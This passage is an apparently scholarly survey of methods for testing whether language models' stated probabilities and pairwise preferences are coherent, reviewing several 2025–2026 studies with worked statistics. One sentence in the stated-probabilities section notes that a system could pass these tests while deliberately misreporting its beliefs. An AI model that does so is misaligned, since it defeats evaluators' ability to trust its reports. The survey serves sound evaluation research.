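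Economists test these theories on finite data with the GRID method (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2020). It builds a grid of all portfolios made up of payouts that occur in the record, plus zero. It then checks whether some utilities and beliefs of the chosen type would rank each purchase at least as high as every affordable portfolio on the grid. Dembo and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on people's portfolio choices.

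Ambiguity aversion does not explain every violation of SARSEU. A maxmin buyer considers a range of probabilities of rain, and uses the lowest to judge a portfolio that pays more in the rain and the highest to judge one that pays more in dry weather. To make both purchases in the SARSEU example, the buyer's lowest probability would have to be at least 0.6 and its highest at most 0.5, which is impossible.

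### Do stated probabilities explain choices?

Evaluators can also ask a system for its probabilities and its decisions separately, then check whether the two are consistent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this for four medical tasks, with 200 cases in each. In one conversation, a model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it received the same evidence and either diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

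If the stated probability that a patient is ill reflects everything the model used to judge this, then also knowing the model's decision should not help predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 90 patients a 40% probability of being ill, and 36 of them are. It diagnoses 30 of the 90, of whom 18 (60%) are ill, and clears the other 60, of whom 18 (30%) are ill. Its decisions therefore reflect information that the stated 40% leaves out.

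Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of model and task failed a statistical test of this condition, but the practical effect was often small. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting illness by about 15% on average for Llama and 5–6% for the others, and the improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations. Some of the improvement might come from rounding, because a model that reports 65% whenever its estimate is between 60% and 70% leaves out information that could still affect its decisions.

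They also checked whether decisions moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. As a patient's stated risk goes up, a model should shift towards actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill. Nine combinations clearly met this condition, and six were consistent with a weaker version of it. Llama violated even the weaker version on the task about children with fever.

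A near-rational decision maker with the stated beliefs could have produced the same data if and only if both conditions hold. Near-rational here includes choosing with some randomness. The proof assumes no particular utility function, but it requires an action's value to depend only on the action and the patient's true condition. If its value could also depend on the evidence the model saw, every model would pass, as happens with utility functions over whole histories.

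Models that did well on these tests were not always coherent in de Finetti's sense. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk at 30%. It also estimates a 50% chance that a further test will be positive, and a risk of 50% after a positive result and 20% after a negative one. The last three estimates imply an overall risk of 35%. Yamin and colleagues checked for conflicts of this kind and found larger errors than in a simple statistical model trained on the true frequencies.

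They compare passing their tests to surviving an attempt at refutation. A sophisticated enough system could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs, as long as its decisions fit the false report.

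## Testing repeated pairwise choices

A language model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the evaluator asks the booking program to choose between Amsterdam and Bangkok 20 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and it picks Amsterdam 14 times. Amsterdam's win rate over Bangkok is 70%. The test for cycles needs one preference per pair, so the evaluator could treat the majority pick as the program's preference. But majority picks are unreliable when the sample is small. If the program's true win rate for Amsterdam is 55%, Bangkok will still come out ahead in 20 trials about a quarter of the time, and the two will tie another 16% of the time. A cycle of majority picks may therefore be due to chance.

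To separate noise from inconsistency, we have to work out which win rates a consistent but noisy chooser would produce.

### Noisy choosers with one score per option

The Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each option X a fixed score s(X). The chance of picking X over Y depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(X over Y) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s(X) − s(Y)))).

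This is the formula we used earlier for sampling at a temperature of 1, where a gap of 1 gave a win rate of 73%.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927. In the version that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted to language models, each option's utility varies from one choice to the next. The chooser draws a utility for each option from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and picks the option with the higher draw. If the draws are independent,

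P(X over Y) = Φ((μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(σ(X)² + σ(Y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, X wins 76% of the time.

### Fitting scores to win rates

Suppose the program chooses ten times from each pair of cities. Amsterdam beats Bangkok eight times, Bangkok beats Cardiff eight times, and Amsterdam beats Cardiff seven times. To find the Bradley–Terry scores that make this record most probable, we can start every score at 0, raise the score of any city that won more often than the model predicts, lower the score of any that won less often, and repeat. The scores stop changing when each city's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which happens at about 0.76 for Amsterdam, 0 for Bangkok and −0.76 for Cardiff.

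| Pair | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam over Bangkok | 80% | 68% |
| Bangkok over Cardiff | 80% | 68% |
| Amsterdam over Cardiff | 70% | 82% |

The fitted scores predict the majority pick for all three pairs, so the fit is perfect by that measure. But they get the strength of the preferences wrong, because they wrongly imply that Amsterdam beats Cardiff more often than it beats Bangkok. The difference between 70% and 80% could easily be noise with ten choices per pair, but almost certainly isn't with 1,000.

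The scores are finite only if we can get from any option to any other through a chain of wins. If Amsterdam never loses, its best-fitting score is infinite. So if a system always gives the same answers, we should use the exact test for cycles instead.

A ranking that fits the choices well is weaker evidence of consistency than passing an exact test. Suppose a program ranks 20 cities and follows the ranking on every pair except one, where it always picks the bottom city over the top one. The ranking predicts 189 of the 190 choices, or 99.5%, but the program fails the exact test because the reversed pair forms a cycle with each of the 18 other cities.

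Because a Bradley–Terry model allows for noise, it gives every possible record of choices some probability, and no single choice can rule it out. The evaluator has to test whether the choices differ from the fitted model's predictions by more than noise would explain.

### Transitivity for win rates

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a system picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. When this holds for all options, some utility function ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when the system picks X over Y at least half the time.

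Strong stochastic transitivity also constrains the size of the win rates. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A's win rate against C must be at least the higher of those two rates. Bradley–Terry choosers always satisfy this condition, because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. The record in the table violates it, since 70% is less than 80%.

Thurstone's model satisfies the strong condition if every option's utility has the same standard deviation, but can violate it if the standard deviations differ. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 10. Then A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 54% of the time, but A beats C only 58% of the time, which violates the strong condition. C's utility varies so much that its lower mean has little effect on how often it wins. The weak condition still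 holds because the option with the higher mean wins most of the time in every pair.

A system can also violate both conditions without ever using an inconsistent ranking. Suppose that before each question, the program draws one of three orderings with equal chance:

| Ordering drawn | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | A | B | A |
| B, then C, then A | B | B | C |
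| C, then A, then B | A | C | C |

A beats B in two of the three orderings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. Every ordering drawn is transitive, but the win rates form a cycle in which each option beats the next two thirds of the time. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785, with orderings in place of voters.

If the program draws a new ordering for each question, a round of three questions produces a cycle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or one third. A program that flipped coins would produce one a quarter of the time. If the program instead keeps one ordering for a whole conversation, asking all three questions in the same conversation never produces a cycle. An evaluator could use this difference to look for a mixture of orderings, although a model might also stay consistent because the conversation includes its earlier answers.

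The mixture is a random utility model in the general sense. We can give the top city in the drawn ordering a utility of 3, the next 2 and the last 1. Each choice then maximises a utility that varies randomly from one choice to the next. The three utilities don't vary independently, because when A gets 3, B always gets 2. The cycle rules out a model that gives each option one fixed score and adds independent noise from the same distribution.

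Three dice show why the words "from the same distribution" matter. The first has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the second has 1, 6 and 8, and the third has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. All three dice average 5 and their rolls are independent, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

Win rates can also be used to test whether a system's choices fit a mixture of orderings. Any single ordering agrees with at most two of the three steps "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in any mixture the three win rates add up to at most 2. With five options or fewer, the win rates fit some mixture if and only if every loop of three options meets this limit in both directions.

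| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Fits a mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | 70% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | Yes | No | No |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | No | No | Yes |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | No | No | No |

### Transitivity tests on Llama models

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested whether ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 met the weak condition and the mixture condition. The models chose between gambles taken from experiments on people, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 or an 8/24 chance of $4.75. The test used five sets of five gambles and six ways of writing the numbers. Each model answered each question 20 times, with the gambles in reverse order half the time.

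Only 11 of 600 statistical tests found substantial evidence of a violation, ten of the mixture condition and one of weak transitivity. All 11 involved models fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions, and seven involved Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the question used both percentages and dollar signs, although the gambles were the same in every format.

Song and colleagues note that for five options, only 12% of all possible sets of win rates satisfy weak transitivity and only 5% fit a mixture of orderings. But a model that flips a coin fits a mixture, because drawing every ordering equally often gives win rates of 50%. A model that always picks the first gamble also fits one if the evaluator pools the two presentation orders. The results for models without fine-tuning consistently favoured the mixture account, and an evaluator would need to check how many of these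 models had win rates close to 50% before crediting them with preferences.

### Utilities for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues applied Thurstone's model on a much larger scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Each pair appeared 20 times, ten in each order.

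Testing all 124,750 pairs would have taken a lot of computation, so by default the researchers sampled about 9,000, using a program designed to pick the most informative comparisons. They fitted a mean and a standard deviation for each outcome and used these to predict the majority choice in pairs they had held back from the fitting.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Chooser that answers at random |
|---|---|---|
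| Held-back majority picks predicted correctly | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average share of answers that went to the more popular option | 90.3% | 58.7% |

(The random chooser gets 58.7% and not 50% because 20 coin flips seldom split evenly.)

Across models, prediction accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, the general knowledge exam. Cycles were rarer in more capable models, and Mazeika and colleagues put their probability below 1% for the largest ones. For GPT-4o, the log probability of a cycle is −1.61, or about 2.5% if the logarithm is base 10.

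They also compared each model's utility for a lottery with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. These values were closer in more capable models, both when the question stated the probabilities and when the model had to judge them. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, more capable models named the option with the highest fitted utility more often. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 36.6% of questions.

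Another experiment used 20 small scenarios, such as one where a man can work hard for a promotion or not bother, to test whether a model valued a starting point according to where it was likely to lead. More capable models fitted this pattern better, but the trend disappeared when the scenarios used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed value systems, some of them troubling. They report that fitted utilities become more alike as models become more capable, that most models cluster on US policy questions, and that some models value certain groups of people more than others. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%.

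The comparison with the random chooser makes it very unlikely that GPT-4o was answering at random. The predictions were correct for 92% of majority picks, but that figure does not show how much of the remaining error came from sampling noise and how much from systematic reversals. Pooling the two orders also makes any habit of favouring the first option look like indifference, as in the Llama tests.

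Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge another problem with comparing models. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured may assign little value to the news that it has been. They also found that simple readouts of the larger models' internal activity could predict the fitted utilities, which is a different kind of evidence that we discuss later.

### One ordering or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a single noisy ranking is the wrong description. They gave seven open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, four tasks with 50 items each:

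- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should hit
- which of two US cities has more people
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life.

The models compared every pair of items under four wordings and in both orders, with random letters as labels.

For each set of three items, the researchers measured how far the win rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They compared the average shortfall with that of simulated choosers whose win rates depended only on the gap between two items' average win rates. The models' shortfall was larger in nearly every case, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

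Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices, however noisy it is, but their test doesn't establish this. They treat strong stochastic transitivity as a property of every random utility model, including Thurstone's, but it need not hold when options have different standard deviations, as they do in Mazeika and colleagues' version. The simulated choosers are also an approximation, which works best when the items' scores are close together. A cycle of majority picks, such as the one in the GPT-OSS example, is stronger evidence, because no version of Thurstone's model with independent normal draws can produce true win rates that form a cycle.

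They then fitted mixtures of up to five Bradley–Terry models. Before each choice, the mixture draws one set of scores, but it sometimes ignores them and picks either option with equal probability. They counted the orderings with a measure that gives less weight to rare ones, so three equally common orderings count as 3, while two orderings with a 90–10 split count as about 1.4.

| Model | Task | Average shortfall beyond noise (percentage points) | Effective number of orderings |
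|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Runaway car | 7.8 | 4.89 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Half-lives | 7.7 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Half-lives | 4.1 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Runaway car | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Jokes | 1.1 | 3.12 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | City populations | 0.02 | 1.11 |

The two measures don't match well. OLMo's choices about half-lives were among the least transitive, but the fit found only one ordering, so a mixture of orderings cannot explain them. Qwen's shortfall on city populations was statistically detectable but too small to matter for most purposes.

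Chawla and colleagues also tested whether the mixtures could predict new choices, by hiding all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time. The mixtures predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases. They helped most with half-lives and the runaway car, and little or not at all with jokes and city populations, even though the fitted mixtures had more than one ordering for five of the seven models on jokes and four on populations. An evaluator should probably not rely on the number of orderings unless the extra orderings also improve predictions.

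An extra ordering also doesn't have to represent a set of values, and some seem to reflect confusion about a fact. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about populations, the most common ordering ranked Denver 41st among the 50 cities, while two others, with a combined weight of 41%, ranked it third.

The runaway-car task gives better evidence of competing values, at least among people. The human answers split into three orderings. The most common, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which resembled the most common human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

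As Chawla and colleagues acknowledge, their method can't distinguish a mixture of rankings from a single ranking with noise correlated across items, and nothing outside the choice data confirms that the multiple rankings exist.

### Reading the scores directly

An evaluator can avoid sampling noise by reading the scores from which a language model samples its answer, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* does. When a model answers with a single letter, standard sampling gives the same probabilities as adding independent random noise to each letter's score and picking the highest total. The noise follows a bell-like curve called a Gumbel distribution, and the temperature sets its size. At a temperature of 1, the win rates follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so the evaluator can calculate them from the scores without asking the question repeatedly.

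This makes every single-letter answer a random utility choice, but only for one prompt. The scores belong to the letters in that prompt, and the same city may score differently on another menu. The cyclic mixture's win rates of two thirds would need a score gap of log 2, or 0.69, on each of the three menus. Any model could have those gaps. But if each city had the same score on every menu, the gaps around the loop would have to add up to zero, and these add up to 2.08. The evaluator therefore has to test consistency across prompts separately.

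The study did this with twelve models that chose between investments. One option might have an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. For models whose scores were hidden, the researchers estimated the same quantities from repeated answers.

The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. The models also reliably rejected investments that were worse in both return and risk, and responded smoothly to gradual changes in the two. They did worse when irrelevant features changed. Although the order of the options stayed fairly stable, moving an option to a different position could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two.

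Every model was risk-averse, though to different degrees. The researchers also fine-tuned an open-weight model to a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched that level.

Pairwise tests cannot detect the effect of a third option. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay tested four small open models that recommended films. The models violated transitivity in 5–13% of cases, but in 37–65% of cases they chose a film from a large menu and then did not choose the same film from a smaller menu that still included it.

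Reading a model's scores for the answer letters works best when the model answers immediately. If it writes out its reasoning first, the score for the final letter depends on that reasoning, so the evaluator would have to sample the reasoning many times and average the scores.

### From rankings to amounts of money

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, applied a stricter test: whether a model's dollar valuations agree with one another. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, descriptions of what a customer wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel. They then asked the models how much the customer would pay at most for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another.

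Suppose a model estimates that a customer would pay at most $300 for flight X, which costs $250, and at most $400 for flight Y, which costs $320. The customer would be $50 better off with X and $80 better off with Y, so Y's price could rise by $30 before the two flights were equally good for them. If the model's direct estimate of that increase is $60, its estimates conflict by $30.

Dollar answers also have to add up across a chain of comparisons. If Y is $10 better than X and Z is $10 better than Y, then Z should be $20 better than X. An answer of $50 would keep the ranking transitive but make the amounts inconsistent.

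Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages, so that random variation in single answers would not count as inconsistency. They divided the questions into nine groups for each model and looked for the dollar values that best fitted each group. For five of the six models, no set of values fitted any of the nine groups within noise. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, the same was true of four groups.

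| Result | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| Typical error of the best-fitting values, flights | 2–5% of the price |
| Typical error, apartments | 2–6% |
| Typical error, hotels | 19–45% |
| Direct comparisons that conflicted with the two separate valuations | 42–88% |
| Comparisons where the two methods favoured opposite offers | 2–13% |
| Direct comparisons that conflicted with a sum along a path | 6–69% |

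Most of the conflicts left the preferred offer unchanged. Qwen had the fewest detected conflicts but the largest error for hotels, which could happen if its answers varied more from one call to the next. Such variation makes real inconsistencies harder to detect, so an evaluator should not choose a model just because it fails fewer tests.

The test assumes that $1 is worth the same to the customer at any price, which may be false for someone on a tight budget. Ford and colleagues also didn't ask people the questions, and the prices people state are known to depend on how the question is worded.

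### Why the studies disagree

Mazeika and colleagues describe language models' preferences as highly coherent, while Chawla and colleagues say that no single ordering explains them. Much of this disagreement comes from the statistics they use. Predicting majority picks tests only the order of the preferences, while strong stochastic transitivity also tests their strength. The three-city record with win rates of 80%, 80% and 70% gets a perfect score on the first test and fails the second. Mazeika and colleagues also use a separate standard deviation for each outcome, which allows patterns that Chawla and colleagues count as violations.

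The tasks probably also contribute. A list that runs from a ceramic mug to an asteroid impact contains many easy comparisons, while a list of 50 jokes may contain few. Ford and colleagues note that people's intransitive choices occur mostly between options of nearly equal value, and the same may be true of models. Investments with only two numerical features should also be easier to rank consistently than people in the path of a car.

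The evidence on how much the choice of models matters is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found more coherence in more capable models, and they tested some models much larger than any in Chawla and colleagues' study. In that study, Gemma 4 31B had a smaller shortfall than the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks. But Qwen 3.6 35B had a larger shortfall than Qwen 2.5 14B on the runaway car task, at 8.6 percentage points against 3.9. Computing both statistics on the same models and options would show how much each factor matters.

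The studies agree more than their titles suggest, since they found the order of a model's preferences more stable than their strength. In the investment study, models ranked options consistently, but the strength of their preferences shifted with the presentation. Ford and colleagues found many conflicting amounts but few reversed choices. This is a reason to be careful with Mazeika and colleagues' claims about how many lives of one group a model would trade for those of another, because these exchange rates depend on how far apart the utilities are as well as on their order.

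Those distances are hard to measure from 20 answers per pair. An option with a true win rate of 86% wins all 20 comparisons about 5% of the time, so a 20–0 result can't reliably distinguish it from an option that wins 99.99% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, an 86% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 1.8, and a 99.99% win rate to a gap of 9.2. The fitted gap therefore depends on comparisons with other options and on the assumed shape of the noise. An evaluator who needs exchange rates should test them directly, for instance with an intensity ladder, which varies the amount of one good in steps.

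## Checking whether measured preferences hold beyond the test

Every test so far assumes that all of a system's answers come from one stable ranking. If that is false, the fitted scores may predict little outside the test. A booking program that prefers Cardiff to Bangkok only when the question mentions Cardiff first could get a high score for Cardiff and still book Bangkok for most customers. An evaluator can check this assumption by changing the questions, first in ways that should make no difference, then in ways that bring them closer to the tasks the system will do in use.

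### Vary the wording, order and labels

The evaluator first rewords each question in a few ways without changing its meaning, puts the options in both orders, and changes their labels, for example from A and B to 1 and 2. Two wordings, two orders and two sets of labels give eight versions of every question. Averaging over the versions removes some bias from the scores but hides how large the bias was, so the evaluator should look at the results for each version before averaging.

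Suppose the program picks Amsterdam over Bangkok 90% of the time when Amsterdam comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. Its average is 70%, the same as for a program that picks Amsterdam 70% of the time in either order. We can separate the preference from the habit by adding a position term b to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(X over Y, with X first) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s(X) − s(Y) + b))).

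When X comes second, we subtract b instead. The program picks Amsterdam 90% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, so the score gap plus b is 2.2 and the gap minus b is 0. The gap and b are therefore both 1.1, which means that order affects the choice as much as the preference for Amsterdam does. Without the habit of favoring the first option, the program would pick Amsterdam 75% of the time.

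The wording and layout of a survey question can substantially change the preferences it measures. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared several templates for survey questions about values. Changing the option labels or reversing the options shifted the measured values more than other template changes did. The design of the questions may have caused some of this shift. Numbers on a rating scale usually indicate how strong the answer is, but the reversed version kept the numbers in ascending order, so 1 was paired with the answer that had been last. A model that had learned to treat high numbers as "more" would look inconsistent even if it had only misread the scale.

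Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found steadier results for nine open-weight models that chose flights, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable choices settled quickly under repeated sampling, and the overall patterns held when the researchers changed the prompt, the order or the temperature. The choice of model affected the results more than the wording did. Both findings could be right, because a model's most common choice can stay the same while its share of the answers changes.

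### Predict choices left out of the fit

Next, the evaluator fits a ranking to some of the choices and uses it to predict the rest, as Mazeika and colleagues did. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did the same for seven models and four kinds of outcome. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

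How informative such a figure is depends on which choices the evaluator hides. If we hide 38 of the 190 pairs among 20 cities, each city still appears in about 15 of the remaining comparisons. Good predictions then show that the ranking can fill in missing comparisons between cities it already covers. A harder test is to hide every answer to one wording of the question. Suppose a program ranks the cities one way when asked "Which would you book?" and in exactly the reverse order when asked "Which should the customer visit?" Scores fitted to the first wording would predict every hidden pair under that wording but get every pair wrong under the second.

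### Vary one valued property by degrees

An intensity ladder tests whether a ranking extends to new options. Each rung describes the same outcome, with one valued property slightly stronger than on the rung before. If the booking program picks Cardiff with a four-hour delay over Amsterdam, and prefers a three-hour delay to a four-hour one, by transitivity it should also pick Cardiff with a three-hour delay over Amsterdam.

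In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built ladders of this kind from the outcomes Mazeika and colleagues had used. They started with 146 statements whose key property could vary in quality, leaving out those that varied only in amount, such as sums of money. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each statement, and human reviewers sent 35 ladders back for revision. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked whether it could recover the order of the seven rungs and whether each step changed only the intended property. After this audit, 100 ladders remained.

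The researchers compared every rung with the same 30 statements, using 20 trials per pair, ten in each order. That makes 4,200 answers per ladder and about 420,000 per model across 100 ladders. The seven win rates for each ladder and comparison statement form a curve, giving 3,000 curves. The main measure is the share of curves that never fall from one rung to the next.

This strict measure penalises any dip, even one caused by a single answer. Ajayi and colleagues therefore added two softer measures. The first finds the steadily rising or steadily falling curve that best fits the win rates, and reports how much of their variation it accounts for (the isotonic R², which is 1 for a perfect fit). The other is the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which looks for a statistically significant upward trend in the individual answers. Here is how the measures treat four made-up curves:

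| Wins out of 20, lowest rung to highest | Never falls? | Isotonic R² | Upward trend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15, 18 | Yes | 1.00 | Yes |
| 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15, 18 | No | 0.997 | Yes |
| 18, 15, 13, 10, 7, 4, 2 | No | 1.00 | No |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | Yes | Undefined | No |

A system that always picks whichever option comes first would produce the last curve. That system would pass the strict measure on all 3,000 curves without reading the statements. The third curve has a perfect R² even though the system prefers every rung to the one above it. An evaluator therefore needs to consider the measures together.

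The table gives the results for ten of the 16 configurations the researchers tested. It also shows how often each model preferred the higher rung when it directly compared two rungs of the same ladder.

| Model | Reasoning | Curves that never fall | Isotonic R² | Curves with an upward trend | Direct comparisons that favour the higher rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 25.3% | 0.853 | 86.1% | 95.8% |
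| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 58.2% | 0.928 | 76.8% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 54.1% | 0.932 | 82.3% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 74.3% | 0.962 | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 41.3% | 0.880 | 77.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 58.6% | 0.914 | 66.3% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 76.0% | 0.930 | 63.5% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 80.1% | 0.955 | 58.0% | 98.2% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | Off | 79.5% | 0.957 | 79.1% | 98.6% |
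| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | On | 70.7% | 0.955 | 75.8% | 97.5% |

Across all 16 configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves never fell. When the models compared two rungs directly, they seldom chose the lower one. GPT-5.4 without reasoning preferred the higher rung in 99% of direct comparisons, yet most of its curves had at least one dip, meaning it chose a better rung less often than a worse one against the same third statement. Such a dip violates strong stochastic transitivity. If the win rate also drops from above 50% to below it, the majority choices form a cycle.

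The strict measure makes a modest error rate look large, because each curve has six steps and a dip on any of them fails the whole curve. If a model dipped independently on 14% of steps, only about 40% of its curves would have no dip, close to GPT-5.4's 41.3%.

Turning on reasoning raised the strict score for all three GPT-5.4 models, from 25.3% to 58.2% for Nano, from 54.1% to 74.3% for Mini, and from 41.3% to 58.6% for the standard model. It also reduced the share of curves with an upward trend, so some of the improvement might come from curves that became flat. That can't explain all of Nano's improvement. With reasoning, 58.2% of its curves never fell and 76.8% had an upward trend, so at least 35% did both, compared with at most 25.3% without reasoning. The same calculation is inconclusive for the two larger models. With reasoning on, GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score fell by almost nine points.

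Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest strict score and the smallest share of upward trends. At least 22% of its curves never fell but had no significant upward trend. A consistent system can produce such a curve, since it should choose all seven rungs over a comparison statement that describes a catastrophe. But we can learn little from such a curve about how the system responds to intensity.

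To check whether intensity mattered at all, Ajayi and colleagues hid a fifth of the 210 rung-and-statement pairs for each ladder and predicted the answers from the rung number and the comparison statement. They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen win had received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen loss. The average was 91.8%, against 66.4% when they shuffled the rung numbers. The models clearly responded to intensity, and the trend test suggests that they mostly did so in the right direction. (That test counts the 20 answers as independent, though a model at a temperature of zero mostly repeats itself, so it probably finds too many trends.)

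The measures gave very different results for GLM-4.5 Base, a model trained only to predict text. Only 10.1% of its curves never fell, but 87.4% had an upward trend. The researchers attribute the low score to curves that run in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with so many upward trends. The scoring method is a likelier cause. They scored this model by the probabilities it gave to each answer, so exact ties would be rare and even a tiny dip would count as a fall.

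Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are, and that coherence does not grow with capability. The first conclusion seems fair if coherence means having no dips. The evidence for the second is weaker. Mini did beat the larger standard model, but six of the 16 configurations belong to the GPT-5.4 family. Developers also often train small models on the outputs of large ones, and the researchers suggest that this might make the small models more coherent.

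The ladders have weaknesses too. The audit checked whether each step changed only one property. Only nine of the 146 ladders passed, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones, so at least 91 of the final 100 have a step that might change more than one property. They also report that strict scores with reasoning were much lower for religion (43%) and personal freedom (39%) than for life and species (89%), and suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training data. But the final set has only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

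### Compare stated rankings with choices in realistic tasks

A system can rank abstract values consistently and then choose differently in a concrete case. Economists distinguish the preferences people state from the preferences their choices reveal. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to language models. They wrote 23 general questions about principles, each in ten paraphrases, and compared how often a model endorsed a principle with how often it followed that principle in specific scenarios. The two rates differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions.

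Some of the differences are not real conflicts. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It would have a car swerve to hit one person instead of five, but not to hit two instead of five. Gu and colleagues count the last answer as a departure from the principle, although a single utility function could give all three answers. Another general question asked whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner, which is a question of fact, but the scenarios told the model to choose as a character.

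GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when it played Peter and the richer one when it played Kate, although the two characters had the same looks and income. When the researchers asked it to justify Kate's choice, it cited compatibility and did not mention gender.

The format of the questions also makes a large difference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in 24 models. The stated rankings came from abstract questions about pairs of values, and the revealed ones from 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side every time. With the same model and dilemmas, the correlation rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions also allowed "equal preference" or "depends" and the researchers ranked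 the values by the decisive answers alone.

The 0.7 figure is not a reliable measure of the overall correlation, because dropping the neutral answers leaves only the comparisons on which the model has a clear view, where we would expect the most agreement. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive answers remained to produce a reliable ranking. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas, but this rarely improved the match and often made it worse.

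Zhou and Ackerman asked whether preferred outcomes work as incentives. They ranked outcomes by each model's choices. The outcomes were policies, or lives saved among people of a given religion or nationality or animals of a given species. They then asked the model to write the same piece twice for a competition. In one prompt, the sponsor promised to fund an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking if the piece won, and in the other, one from the bottom third. The pieces were essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Three language models judged each pair without seeing the promised outcomes.

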